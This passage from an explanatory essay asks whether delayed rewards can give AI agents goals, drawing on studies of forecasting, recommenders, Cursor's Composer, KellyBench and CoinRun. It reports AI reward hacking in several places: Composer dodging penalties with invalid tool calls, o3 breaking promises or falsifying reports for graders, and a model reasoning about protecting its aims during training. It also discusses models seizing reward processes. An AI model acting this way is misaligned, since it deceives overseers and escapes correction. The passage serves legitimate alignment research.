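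Discarding late answers could also bias training, since a postponed event may differ from one that took place as planned. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. The models could also look up betting odds during their searches, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy those odds rather than from learning about the world.

### From predicting citations to proposing research

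Citations take years to accumulate, so they are a natural test of whether a model can learn from late outcomes. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict citations and another to propose research ideas. Only the first learned from real citation counts.

To train the predictor, the researchers formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar date, but one had many more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and received a reward of 1 if it was right. Training with GRPO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and its accuracy on papers from 2025 from 71.7% to 83.1%.

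The predictor seems to have learned more than which authors are famous or which topics are popular. Its accuracy still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by author and institution, or by topic. It also improved on pairs ranked by peer reviewers' scores. However, papers from 2025 had had little time to attract citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers gain citations slowly at first. The test on the 2025 papers therefore measured early popularity more than lasting influence.

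The second model was given a recent paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. A trained predictor then compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Training used 4,000 starting papers. It did not use citations to the model's own ideas, because nobody had carried them out or published them.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on whether the trained or untrained model's idea had more potential. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time. When the rewards came from a predictor that had never been trained on citations, the idea-writing model still won 73.0% of the time. Since 50% would be a tie, most of the advantage came without citation data. Training the predictor on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the starting papers dated from after the training period.

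This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict citations, but weak evidence that it can learn to propose research that gets cited. The records include how often people cited a paper, but not how often they would have cited its authors' second-best idea. The predictor's scores stand in for those missing counts, and the idea-writing model is trained to produce whatever scores highly. The three language models that voted on the ideas might have the same biases as the predictor. A stronger test would have researchers carry out a random selection of ideas from both models and count the citations a few years later.

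### Recommenders that wait for people to return

Recommendation systems offer the clearest cases of training on the delayed effects of actions. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Its reward depends on how soon a person returns after closing the app, which is usually after several hours but sometimes after days.

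The recommender's action is only eight numbers, each a weight between 0 and 4 for one kind of viewer response. Whenever someone requests more videos, other models predict that person's responses to each candidate, including how long they will watch and whether they will like or share it. The app adds up the weighted predictions for each video and shows the six with the highest totals.

A person may make many requests in a visit, but the time until they return counts only after the last one. A critic passes credit back to earlier requests by learning to predict the total time between visits from each situation and action. Cai and colleagues apply no discount within a visit, so the return time doesn't shrink as credit passes back, and a discount factor of 0.95 between visits.

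They also had to account for luck and for differences between users. They trained separate policies for frequent and occasional users, and divided each return time by its predicted value. A return after 10 hours is a good sign about the recommendations if the user normally returns after 20 hours, but a bad sign if the user normally returns after 5. The agent also received early rewards for watch time, likes and comments, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

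In the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly divided users between this system and one that searched for good weights without reinforcement learning. The gains grew for about 100 days. By then, people were opening the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, one-day retention was 0.053% higher, and seven-day retention was 0.063% higher.

These gains are tiny, but a very large platform can detect them. If 60% of users return the next day, as in the company's simulator, and 0.053% is a relative increase, the earlier sample-size formula gives a required sample of about 75 million user-days. A small shop could not collect that much data, but a company with more than 100 million users might do so in about a day.

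The live results don't show how much of the improvement came from the late reward, because the system also used early rewards. The simulator provides some evidence. The average return time was 2.036 days for the comparison system, 1.961 for a basic version that learned only from return times, and 1.892 for the full version. The basic version therefore achieved about half of the improvement with simulated users, without the early rewards and other additions.

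Kuaishou has continued with this approach. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of relationships between viewers and video creators. In November and December 2024, the company tested it on 20% of its short-video users. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

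Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, has relied more on surrogates. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that predicting whether people would save an image and come back to it improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several such signals, and notes that policy gradients are often hard to train and to deploy across different parts of an app. Companies with enough users to learn directly from late outcomes may therefore still prefer an early signal, as Spotify did with podcasts.

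### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the feedback takes only moments. Programmers take longer to respond to edits by Composer, the company's coding agent, but usually do so within an hour.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if there are no serious problems. Because the cycle is short, almost all the data comes from the version being updated. Cursor doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses,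 but says the rewards are noisy and progress requires large batches.

In a controlled comparison, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The first result is more relevant here because whether an edit survives is a delayed outcome.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally left attempts with invalid tool requests out of training, so Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

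Mistakes like these are relatively quick to correct when a cycle takes five hours. If the shop agent found a similar loophole in its day-90 reward, the developers would have to wait another 90 days for the first results from a corrected version.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unsupervised for longer, so users will respond only every few hours or less often. They hope this feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That may be true, but rarer feedback also spreads each reward over more actions, and it is not yet clear which effect is larger.

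### Replaying a season of betting

A simulator can run through months of events in hours, but it must correctly predict the effects of the agent's actions. Replaying past football matches nearly meets this requirement for a betting agent, since a small bet changes neither the match nor the odds. The records show what any other bet would have earned, so developers can test a new strategy on an old season, but they can't test one on an old quarter in the shop.

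*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which had 120 match days. The agent starts with a sum of money, years of match statistics and bookmakers' odds. It writes its own forecasting software, places at least one bet on each match day, and sees the results before moving on to the next. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

The reward doesn't wait for the end of the season. After match day t, it is:

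rₜ = log(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ)

Here Wₜ is the agent's money before that day's bets, and Wₜ₊₁ is its money afterwards. The intermediate amounts cancel in the sum, as they do in reward shaping, so the agent gets feedback 120 times but its total reward depends only on its starting and final money.

*KellyBench* includes three older seasons for training, but Grady and colleagues report only how well existing models could bet in early 2026. Their results provide no evidence on whether training with these rewards would work. All five models in the main test lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

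Results varied greatly even though every run faced the same matches. GPT-5.4's worst run lost 32.9% and its best gained 34.1%, so the final total from a single season would be a poor guide to which strategy was better. Running thousands of copies would help, but they would all share the surprises of that season, and an agent trained on three seasons might simply learn what happened in those three.

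A model may even be able to recall the outcome of a replayed event. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but it still relied on its forecasting software, as its instructions required. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that models were exploiting such memories. Training would make this harder to prevent, because an agent that quietly used what it remembered would earn higher rewards. Once models do well on the replayed version, Grady and colleagues plan to build a live one, which would remove the problem but require waiting for outcomes again.

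In *Scaling to Long Horizons* (AI Engineer, 2026), a talk by the founders of General Reasoning, which made *KellyBench*, Chengxi Taylor says developers have two options when episodes take weeks. They can leave expensive processors idle until the results arrive, or train on a critic's estimate of the results and accept its errors. The company has found that data can usually be up to eight updates old. This limit is much stricter than the mathematics experiments suggested, and it would rule out daily updates for the shop.

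### What the studies measured about goals

These studies measured accuracy, retention, accepted edits and money, but none tested whether training had given a model a goal. Some studies also measured how widely a skill carried over, such as from yes-or-no questions to numerical ones, or from citations to reviewers' scores. Such transfer is not evidence of a particular goal, because one skill can serve many goals.

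Forecasting past events could not show whether a model had the goal of being accurate. A model with the goal of making its forecasts come true and a model that only reports probabilities would earn the same rewards, because neither can affect the events. They might behave differently if people acted on their forecasts. For example, a widely trusted prediction that a bank will fail could help cause the failure.

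In Kuaishou's system, the critic, which guides training, predicts when people will return. When the app is in use, a separate network chooses the eight weights directly. Cai and colleagues did not examine whether that network represents return times or has only learned which weights suit which users.

Of these cases, Composer's loopholes come closest to evidence about goals. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken tool requests as deliberate, as if the model were trying to avoid a bad reward. A habit could explain them equally well. On difficult tasks, ordinary attempts usually failed, so training made them less likely. Attempts with broken requests were not penalized, so they became relatively more common. Cursor could have tested for a habit by telling the model, without further training, that broken requests now counted as failures. If the model kept making them, that would point to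 a habit. If it stopped, it might have been pursuing reward or just following instructions.

A model's written statements about its aims are also unreliable evidence. In *KellyBench*, nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets so that money grows as fast as possible over the long run. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for the formula but never used it to place bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, but after repeated errors in its tool requests, it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

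## Can a late reward shape a goal, and which one?

A shop agent that earns more after training may have better habits, a stronger goal, or both. How the day-90 reward can affect a goal depends first on whether the model already has some version of that goal.

A language model has been trained on text about many shopkeepers who try to maximize profit. It already represents profit and can predict what someone who wants profit would do. Before it is trained on the late reward, it might act like such a person in some fiscal quarters and like a manager who chases sales in others. The reward then only has to select between these goals by changing how often the model acts on each.

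Building a goal is harder. If the owner scored the agent with a secret formula that matched nothing in the model's training text, the model would have to form a representation of what the formula measures and connect that representation to its choices.

Reinforcement learning seems to select from what a model already has much more than it builds anything new. Morris and colleagues cite work finding that it generally amplifies abilities the original model already has, and their success with only 13 trained parameters is consistent with this. This evidence is about abilities rather than goals, but a pretrained model has presumably learned many goals from its training text, just as it learned abilities.

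### One disposition behind 40 decisions

The estimates that follow apply the earlier formulas to the shop and do not come from a published study. Suppose the agent has one of two dispositions, meaning lasting tendencies to choose in a certain way. With the first, it picks the more profitable option in all 40 decisions. With the second, it picks the less profitable option every time, perhaps because it is chasing sales. Each decision is worth $50, so the two dispositions differ by $2,000 in expected profit:

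n ≈ 31.4 × 5,000²/2,000² ≈ 196 shops

Detecting the effect of a single decision takes 314,000 shops. The disposition has 40 times the effect, and the required sample size falls with the square of the effect, so detecting it takes 1,600 times fewer shops, or about 196. That figure compares a profit-seeking agent with one that is always wrong, which is an extreme comparison. A profit-seeking agent earns only $1,000 more than one that decides by coin toss, and detecting that difference takes about 785 shops.

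We can also count the bits. If half the shops have each disposition, the choice between them moves profit $1,000 above or below the middle, and one shop's profit provides at most:

½ log₂(1 + 1,000²/5,000²) ≈ 0.028 bits

Picking one goal out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the developers need at least 350 shops. The same limit holds for any set of goals whose expected profits lie within $2,000 of each other, because profit varies most when half the goals have the highest expected profit and half have the lowest.

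The real number could be far higher, depending on how the 1,024 goals differ. They might be combinations of ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether the agent cares about repeat customers. Or one goal might earn much more than the rest, which all earn the same. In that case nearly every shop pursues one of the other goals, and its profit reveals very little.

| How the 1,024 goals differ | Most bits per shop | Fewest shops for 10 bits |
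|---|---|---|
| Best case: every shop splits the remaining goals evenly, $2,000 apart | 0.028 | 350 |
| Ten independent traits, each worth $200 | 0.0029 | 3,500 |
| One goal earns $2,000 more than all the others, and the agent tries each equally often | 0.00011 | 89,000 |

Even so, a large company could run 350 or 3,500 shops at once and would see their profits after one quarter. Whether the developers could use those profits as a reward depends on how the agent behaves before training.

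The agent has to pursue different goals in different shops. If it pursues profit in half of them, 196 shops are enough to detect the $2,000 advantage. If it does so in 1%, the developers need about 5,000 shops, and at 0.1% they need about 49,000. If it never pursues profit, the reward can't strengthen that goal.

The agent also has to stick to one goal for the whole quarter. If it switches between the two dispositions at random from one decision to the next, it gets roughly half the decisions right in nearly every shop, and no shop's result shows what a consistent approach would earn. Even if a single setting in the network could shift all 40 decisions together, finding out which way to move it would take about 7,800 shops.

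A goal that affects only 10 of the 40 decisions is worth $500, and detecting its effect takes about 3,100 shops. Competence matters just as much. An agent that wants profit but can identify the better option only 55% of the time earns just $100 more than one that chooses by coin toss, and detecting that difference takes 78,500 shops. So the late reward will hardly strengthen a desire for profit in an agent that is bad at earning it.

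Finally, the model must already represent the goal. Suppose a new representation required setting only 1,000 parameters, each storing about 2 bits. At 0.028 bits per shop, supplying those 2,000 bits would take the profits of at least 70,000 shops. The model could do without most of those shops by forming the representation from its sales records and customers' messages, which contain far more information than the reward. The reward would then only have to connect that representation to the agent's choices.

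### How training reinforces a written aim

Because language models reason in words, a late reward can strengthen a goal unusually directly. On day 1, the shop agent might write in its notes, "My aim is to finish the quarter with as much profit as possible." The sentence stays in its context and can influence all 40 decisions, so it could keep the agent to one goal for the whole quarter.

With a terminal reward, the policy gradient multiplies the update for every token in the episode, including those in that sentence, by the same number. Suppose the agent writes the sentence in half the shops, and those shops average $21,000 in profit while the others average $19,000. With a baseline of $20,000, the sentence receives an average credit of +1,000, and whatever the agent wrote in its place receives −1,000. The agent will therefore write the sentence more often in later quarters. A remark about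 the weather would gain nothing on average, because it would appear equally often in good and bad quarters.

However, this may reinforce the words without changing the motive. The agent might write about profit when it is imitating a business-school report, and the same style might lead it to compare suppliers carefully. The comparisons would raise profit, and the sentence about profit would receive credit because it appears alongside them. *KellyBench* gives an example of words without action, in which models wrote code for a betting formula and never used it.

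*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can act on its beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that written reasoning often does not match the final action. Developers who find no stated aim therefore cannot conclude that the model has none.

Developers could test the objection by changing "profit" to "market share" in the agent's day-1 notes and seeing whether it sets different prices on day 40. If it does, the words guide its choices. Developers could then remove the notes. If the agent still pursued profit, it would have the goal somewhere other than in its notes.

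A written aim that reliably guides the agent in new situations would count as a goal by the definition used here. But it might be fragile, since a user could perhaps replace it with a single instruction.

### Goals that earn the same profit

A reward can strengthen a desire for profit much more easily than it can favour that desire over a similar one. An agent that wants market share will also find reliable suppliers, answer customers and keep popular products in stock. It earns less only when the two aims conflict, for example when it could win customers by selling below cost. If each conflict costs it $50, the number of conflicts per shop determines how many shops it takes for the reward to favour profit reliably.

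| Decisions on which the goals conflict | Difference in 90-day profit | Shops needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,000 | 196 |
| 10 | $500 | 3,140 |
| 4 | $200 | 19,600 |
| 1 | $50 | 314,000 |
| 0 | $0 | No number is enough |

A noisy late reward can therefore favour something like profit fairly quickly and still leave the exact goal open for decades.

An agent that wants its owner's approval is also hard to rule out, particularly if the owner's early judgments of its work are part of the reward. An agent that wants the reward itself is even harder to rule out. If the reward is the profit figure in the day-90 report, this agent gets at least as much reward as one that wants real profit. It gets more whenever it finds a way to inflate the figure, and then extra shops would only make training favour it more reliably.

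The reward does provide some evidence about how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent that cares about profit over five years spends $1,000 building customer loyalty, which pays off in the second year. By day 90 it is $1,000 behind, and about 785 shops would be enough to detect the loss. Training would make such investments rarer.

Carlsmith illustrates the general point with month-long episodes. Training on them directly penalises a model for ignoring what happens within the month, but creates no direct pressure to care about anything later. It also penalises a model that gives up reward within the month to get a later result, though a model can avoid this penalty by behaving well to protect its goal.

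He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, partly because a model trained on them would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. He also suspects that goals spanning a month are more likely to extend indefinitely than goals spanning five minutes, though he says it isn't clear how to justify this. The first reason seems stronger, but it is about how a model reasons, and a model can plan for the distant future without having any particular goal for it.

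### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration of two aims that earn the same reward uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In the version described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level, so the reward is terminal.

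During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. The reward had been correct throughout, but reaching the coin and reaching the end earned exactly the same points in every training level, as in the bottom row of the table.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, which separated the two aims in those levels, made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

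The shop's developers would need far more data, because outside luck affects a shop's results much more than it affects a CoinRun level. Suppose market share and profit conflict in 2% of shops, and pursuing market share costs $2,000 in each of those. Averaged over all shops, the difference is only $40, which takes about 490,000 shops to detect. If the developers could recognise the shops with a conflict and compare only those, they would need 196 of them, which would take about 9,800 shops to find.

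Information about the right goal doesn't have to come from rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from those levels, and came to pursue the coin correctly. A shop agent might similarly learn something from cases where sales rose and profit fell, even before any day-90 result arrived.

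*CoinRun* also gives an idea of how much training it might take to build a goal-like tendency from scratch. The standard agent trained for 200 million steps, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so it played at least 200,000 levels. That is about 1,000 times the 196 shops in the most favourable estimate. The comparison overstates the training needed for the tendency alone, because the agent also had to learn to see, jump and avoid enemies.

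#### What decides between tied goals

When two aims earn the same reward, which one a network adopts depends on how it learns. In the original CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions and the part that predicted reward, called the critic, learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

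People who describe this experiment usually call "move right" the agent's goal. That is doubtful by the definition used here, because an agent can always move right without representing any outcome. A habit of running right and dodging obstacles would produce the same behaviour.

In a maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to find a yellow line that appeared in random places, so the goal it learned could not be a direction. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

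According to the paper, a substitute should have an advantage if it is simpler than the intended goal or if the agent achieves it more often. This is a particular concern when the reward is late. The shop makes sales every day but receives its profit figure only once. A longer episode also contains more intermediate results that usually go with a good ending, and an agent might learn to pursue any of them. Nobody appears to have measured whether longer delays make agents more likely to learn substitutes.

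### Does the agent come to want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that an agent trained on a reward with policy-gradient methods will not necessarily end up wanting that reward, although people often assume it will. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking need not have been about the reward.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and throw it away. The reward doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the robot's behaviour. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would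 turn the robot into one that cares about button presses and puts less rubbish in the bin.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, and the agent learned to pursue something other than points.

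In the shop, what the late reward strengthens therefore depends on what the agent thought about during the 90 days. If the agent compared suppliers and never considered its score, a good quarter could not have strengthened a desire for a high score. The reward also won't strengthen thinking about suppliers if the agent does it equally in every quarter.

The argument is persuasive for agents trained from scratch, but weaker for language models. A pretrained model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, graders and test scores, so thoughts about reward can appear in its first attempts, and training can strengthen them if they help it earn reward. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed how pretraining affects the argument.

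He also noted that a broad range of tasks might favour reward-focused thinking. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, both tasks can strengthen the thought of earning a high score, while only the mazes strengthen its maze-solving thoughts. This is the shop calculation on a larger scale, with one disposition behind decisions in thousands of tasks instead of 40. Most of those tasks would reward the model quickly, so it could have a strong tendency to seek reward before it ran a shop.

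### Evidence from language models

The study by Højmark and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found signs of such a tendency. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that changes with what the model believes its grader rewards. In one test, the prompt asked a late version of a model for a random odd number but also contained a stray note suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

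Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training. They wrote fictional news articles, textbooks and research papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other version reverses both preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is:

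grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when the grader rewards loops)

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. This comparison resembles the contingency test for rats, in which experimenters change what pressing a lever does and watch whether the pressing changes.

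The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late stages, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed close to zero. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become more responsive to whatever they read in the documents.

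To check the method, they measured models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. One of these, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected it less.

The tendency also affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version of o3 was much more influenced than the early version by what it believed the grader rewarded when deciding whether to keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports for a regulator, gave a similar result.

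This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a broad disposition, not just skill at particular tasks. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

A model that seeks reward can also be wrong about what earns it. OpenAI has studied "metagaming", which is reasoning about tests and oversight that goes beyond the task described. It gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that following every instruction will score well. By the end of training, metagaming had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. A shop agent would get only four chances a year to discover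 such a mistake, so it could keep pursuing the wrong thing for a long time.

#### Do broader aims change too?

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that when a model learned to cheat on the rewards in realistic training tasks, it could also misbehave well outside those tasks. If that is common, a model that learned to exploit a loophole in the shop's profit figure could also misbehave in work unrelated to the shop.

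The effect is not inevitable. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a forum post, quotes a study that ran some of the same tests on another model trained with reinforcement learning and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on those tests. The model did take misaligned actions elsewhere, but it never adopted the openly malicious persona seen in some earlier experiments. The study omitted the other tests, so its result limits how general the effect can be but does not refute it.

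In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 sometimes considered whether its actions would become training data, during ordinary tests that did not mention training or future models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

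This was rare. *Misaligned!* quotes Apollo's estimate of 1 or 2 cases per thousand attempts. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, though they discuss other explanations. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad aims.

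The evidence is mainly what the model wrote, so the earlier objection about words and motives applies. But if such reasoning did guide a model's actions, the reward would be less able to select a goal. Suppose a shop agent wanted market share but pursued profit throughout training so that the developers would not change it. It would earn the same profits as an agent that wanted profit, so the reward could not distinguish the two, however many shops they ran.

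None of these studies tested rewards that arrive months after the action. They show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a disposition that carries over between tasks, but not that day-90 profits would do so despite the noise in the shop's results. Researchers could test this directly by training an agent on those profits and saving copies at different stages. They could then give two copies from each stage opposite beliefs about whether a certain choice, such as a large order from a new supplier, raises final profit. If the difference between the two copies' choices grew during training, and also appeared in businesses unlike those used in training, the late reward would probably have strengthened a goal.

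## Can a model acquire long-term goals without long-delayed rewards?

The shop's developers might never train the agent on day-90 profit. They could instead reward it for each good week and then leave it in charge of the business for five years. Whether its goals would extend to the fifth year depends on how goals carry over beyond the period that training covers, and researchers disagree about what to expect.

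The length of a training episode does not determine how long a task the model can complete or how far in the future its goal lies. A goal can also be further away than anything its holder can plan for. For example, a ten-year-old who wants to be an astronaut has a goal that is decades away but may struggle to plan a weekend.

### The case for expecting short-term reward-seeking

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made this case to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He agrees that developers could quite easily accidentally train a model to deceive them. But he said "we're not going to do reinforcement learning over the course of one-year trajectories", and he expects episodes to last a month at most. His default prediction is that a model trained this way will take any opportunity it finds to get a high score by the end of the episode, including by cheating.

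Shah considers this very different from an ambitious goal that would give a model a reason to take over the world, which he thinks would have to concern outcomes much further in the future. He grants that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out.

The calendar arithmetic supports his premise, since ten successive updates with year-long episodes would take ten years.

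However, this limit applies to calendar time, and a simulated shop could run through ten years in an hour. If the reward were the shop's profit in year 10, training would directly penalise an agent that neglected year 10. The agent might then also care about a real shop's profit ten years ahead, although it had never waited more than an hour for a reward. Or it might only have learned to score well in the simulator. If the simulated customers behaved unlike real ones, the agent might even care about a real shop's long-term profit without knowing how to achieve it.

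Shah's prediction about what the model learns is less certain than his premise. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards, but they did not measure how far into the future the model's goals extend. Its goal might be a high score this week, or high scores for as long as possible. If nothing it does this week affects next week's score, the model gets the same reward with either goal. The one-week limit would then have to come from something other than the reward, such as what the model already understands about tasks and deadlines.

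### Does training put a time limit on a goal?

As Carlsmith argues, training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. A longer episode extends the period that training can reward, but some later period always remains outside it.

Training penalises a longer-term goal only when pursuing it reduces reward, and how often that happens depends on the task. A model running a real shop would have many ways to sacrifice this quarter's profit for next year's. Such trade-offs are almost absent from a typical coding exercise, because the developers delete the files when it ends, so even a model that cares about next year can do little except finish the exercise. Much of current training may therefore leave a model's concern for later outcomes roughly as it was after pretraining.

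Training may also favour whichever goal is simplest. Carlsmith doubts that a time limit of "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than one of "a month". A goal with no time limit might be simpler than either, since the network would not have to represent the limit. But a language model's training data includes many deadlines, so representing one more probably adds very little complexity.

Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that longer episodes matter depends on how a model stores its goals. If a goal is like a setting in a general-purpose planner, training could extend its time horizon from a month to a century by changing that setting. If a goal is spread across many beliefs, habits of attention and rules of thumb, a longer-term goal needs more of them, and a model trained on month-long tasks already has some. The maze-solving network described earlier represented each of its goals in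 several places, which is slight evidence that goals are spread out in this way.

A model with no goal beyond a month-long episode may still cause trouble. Carlsmith notes that a model seeking reward within a month would have an incentive to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if this would bring it reward in time. Shah's distinction between short-term and ambitious goals is therefore less reassuring for month-long episodes than for week-long ones, and it becomes less reassuring as models learn to do more in a month.

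Developers can also give a model a long-term goal much more easily, by writing one in its instructions. Carlsmith suggests that this may be the best way to get an AI to maximise a company's profit over a year. The developers would build an agent around a trained language model and tell it what to achieve, without using a year's profit as a training reward. Like the aim in the shop agent's notes, such a goal could be real but easy to replace. The model in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) showed this kind of persistence when it kept working for long periods on tasks that people had assigned, rather than on aims of its own.

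Developers can also reward short-term behaviour for its expected long-term results. Carlsmith describes this as deliberately causing goal misgeneralisation, because the developers want the model to care about outcomes that its reward does not depend on. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin showed the same kind of failure.

### What short tasks teach about the long run

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They contrast engineers, whose work others can judge on its own merits, with chief executives, whose strategies nobody can confidently assess until the results arrive. They argue that the real world is chaotic, so beyond some point even a much more intelligent planner predicts little better than a simple rule of thumb. Short-term goals also suit current training methods, which need large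 amounts of data that developers can grade.

They support this with data on Swedish men. Chief executives of large firms had scored lower than doctors on the army's cognitive tests, but earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence that intelligence matters little for long-term planning, because chief executives also have decades of experience and companies don't choose them by test score. The argument about chaos is stronger, but chaos only limits how well a model can achieve a long-term goal, and a model can have a goal that it is bad at achieving.

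A reply to the essay accepts that training on short tasks makes models worse at complex skills that developers can judge only after a long time, but argues that this doesn't prevent a model from pursuing a long-term goal. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is about as short-term as a task can be, yet they know a lot about how companies grow and fail over decades. A model with that knowledge can judge which actions are likely to have a given effect years later. The reply therefore predicts that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model to pursue long-term goals, or that the model might come to pursue them without such training.

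Planning could extend from 100 days to 10,000 in several ways. A model that can predict one month ahead can apply the same prediction repeatedly, though the errors will add up. A model that has learned to combine hours into days and days into weeks might combine months into years in the same way. A model could also acquire money and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, and decide later what to do with them. Training on gradually longer tasks would eliminate methods that fail as tasks get longer, and the rest would be more likely to work on tasks longer than any in training.

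These are arguments about ability. The reply also describes two ways in which short-term training could favour long-term goals themselves.

#### When developers penalise what they find later

Suppose 1,000 copies of the shop agent each receive a reward for the profit figure on day 90. 950 copies pursue only a high figure on that day, and they inflate it by recording sales that customers will later cancel. The other 50 pursue profit over several years, so they don't record these sales, because the cancellations would reduce later profit. On day 150 the developers discover the cancelled sales and penalise the 950 copies. Training now favours the 50 with long-term goals, although the developers only wanted an honest figure for one quarter.

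The penalty would also favour copies that cared only about the quarter but reported its results honestly, if there were any. So the developers might end up with an agent that doesn't tamper with its figures, or one that tampers only in ways nobody will notice later. Both would look the same until they had a chance to cheat without ever being caught.

This mechanism technically uses a delayed reward, since the penalty arrives 60 days after the quarter ends. But the developers know exactly which act the penalty is for, so almost none of the shop's noise interferes with credit assignment. A few hundred cases could therefore have a large effect.

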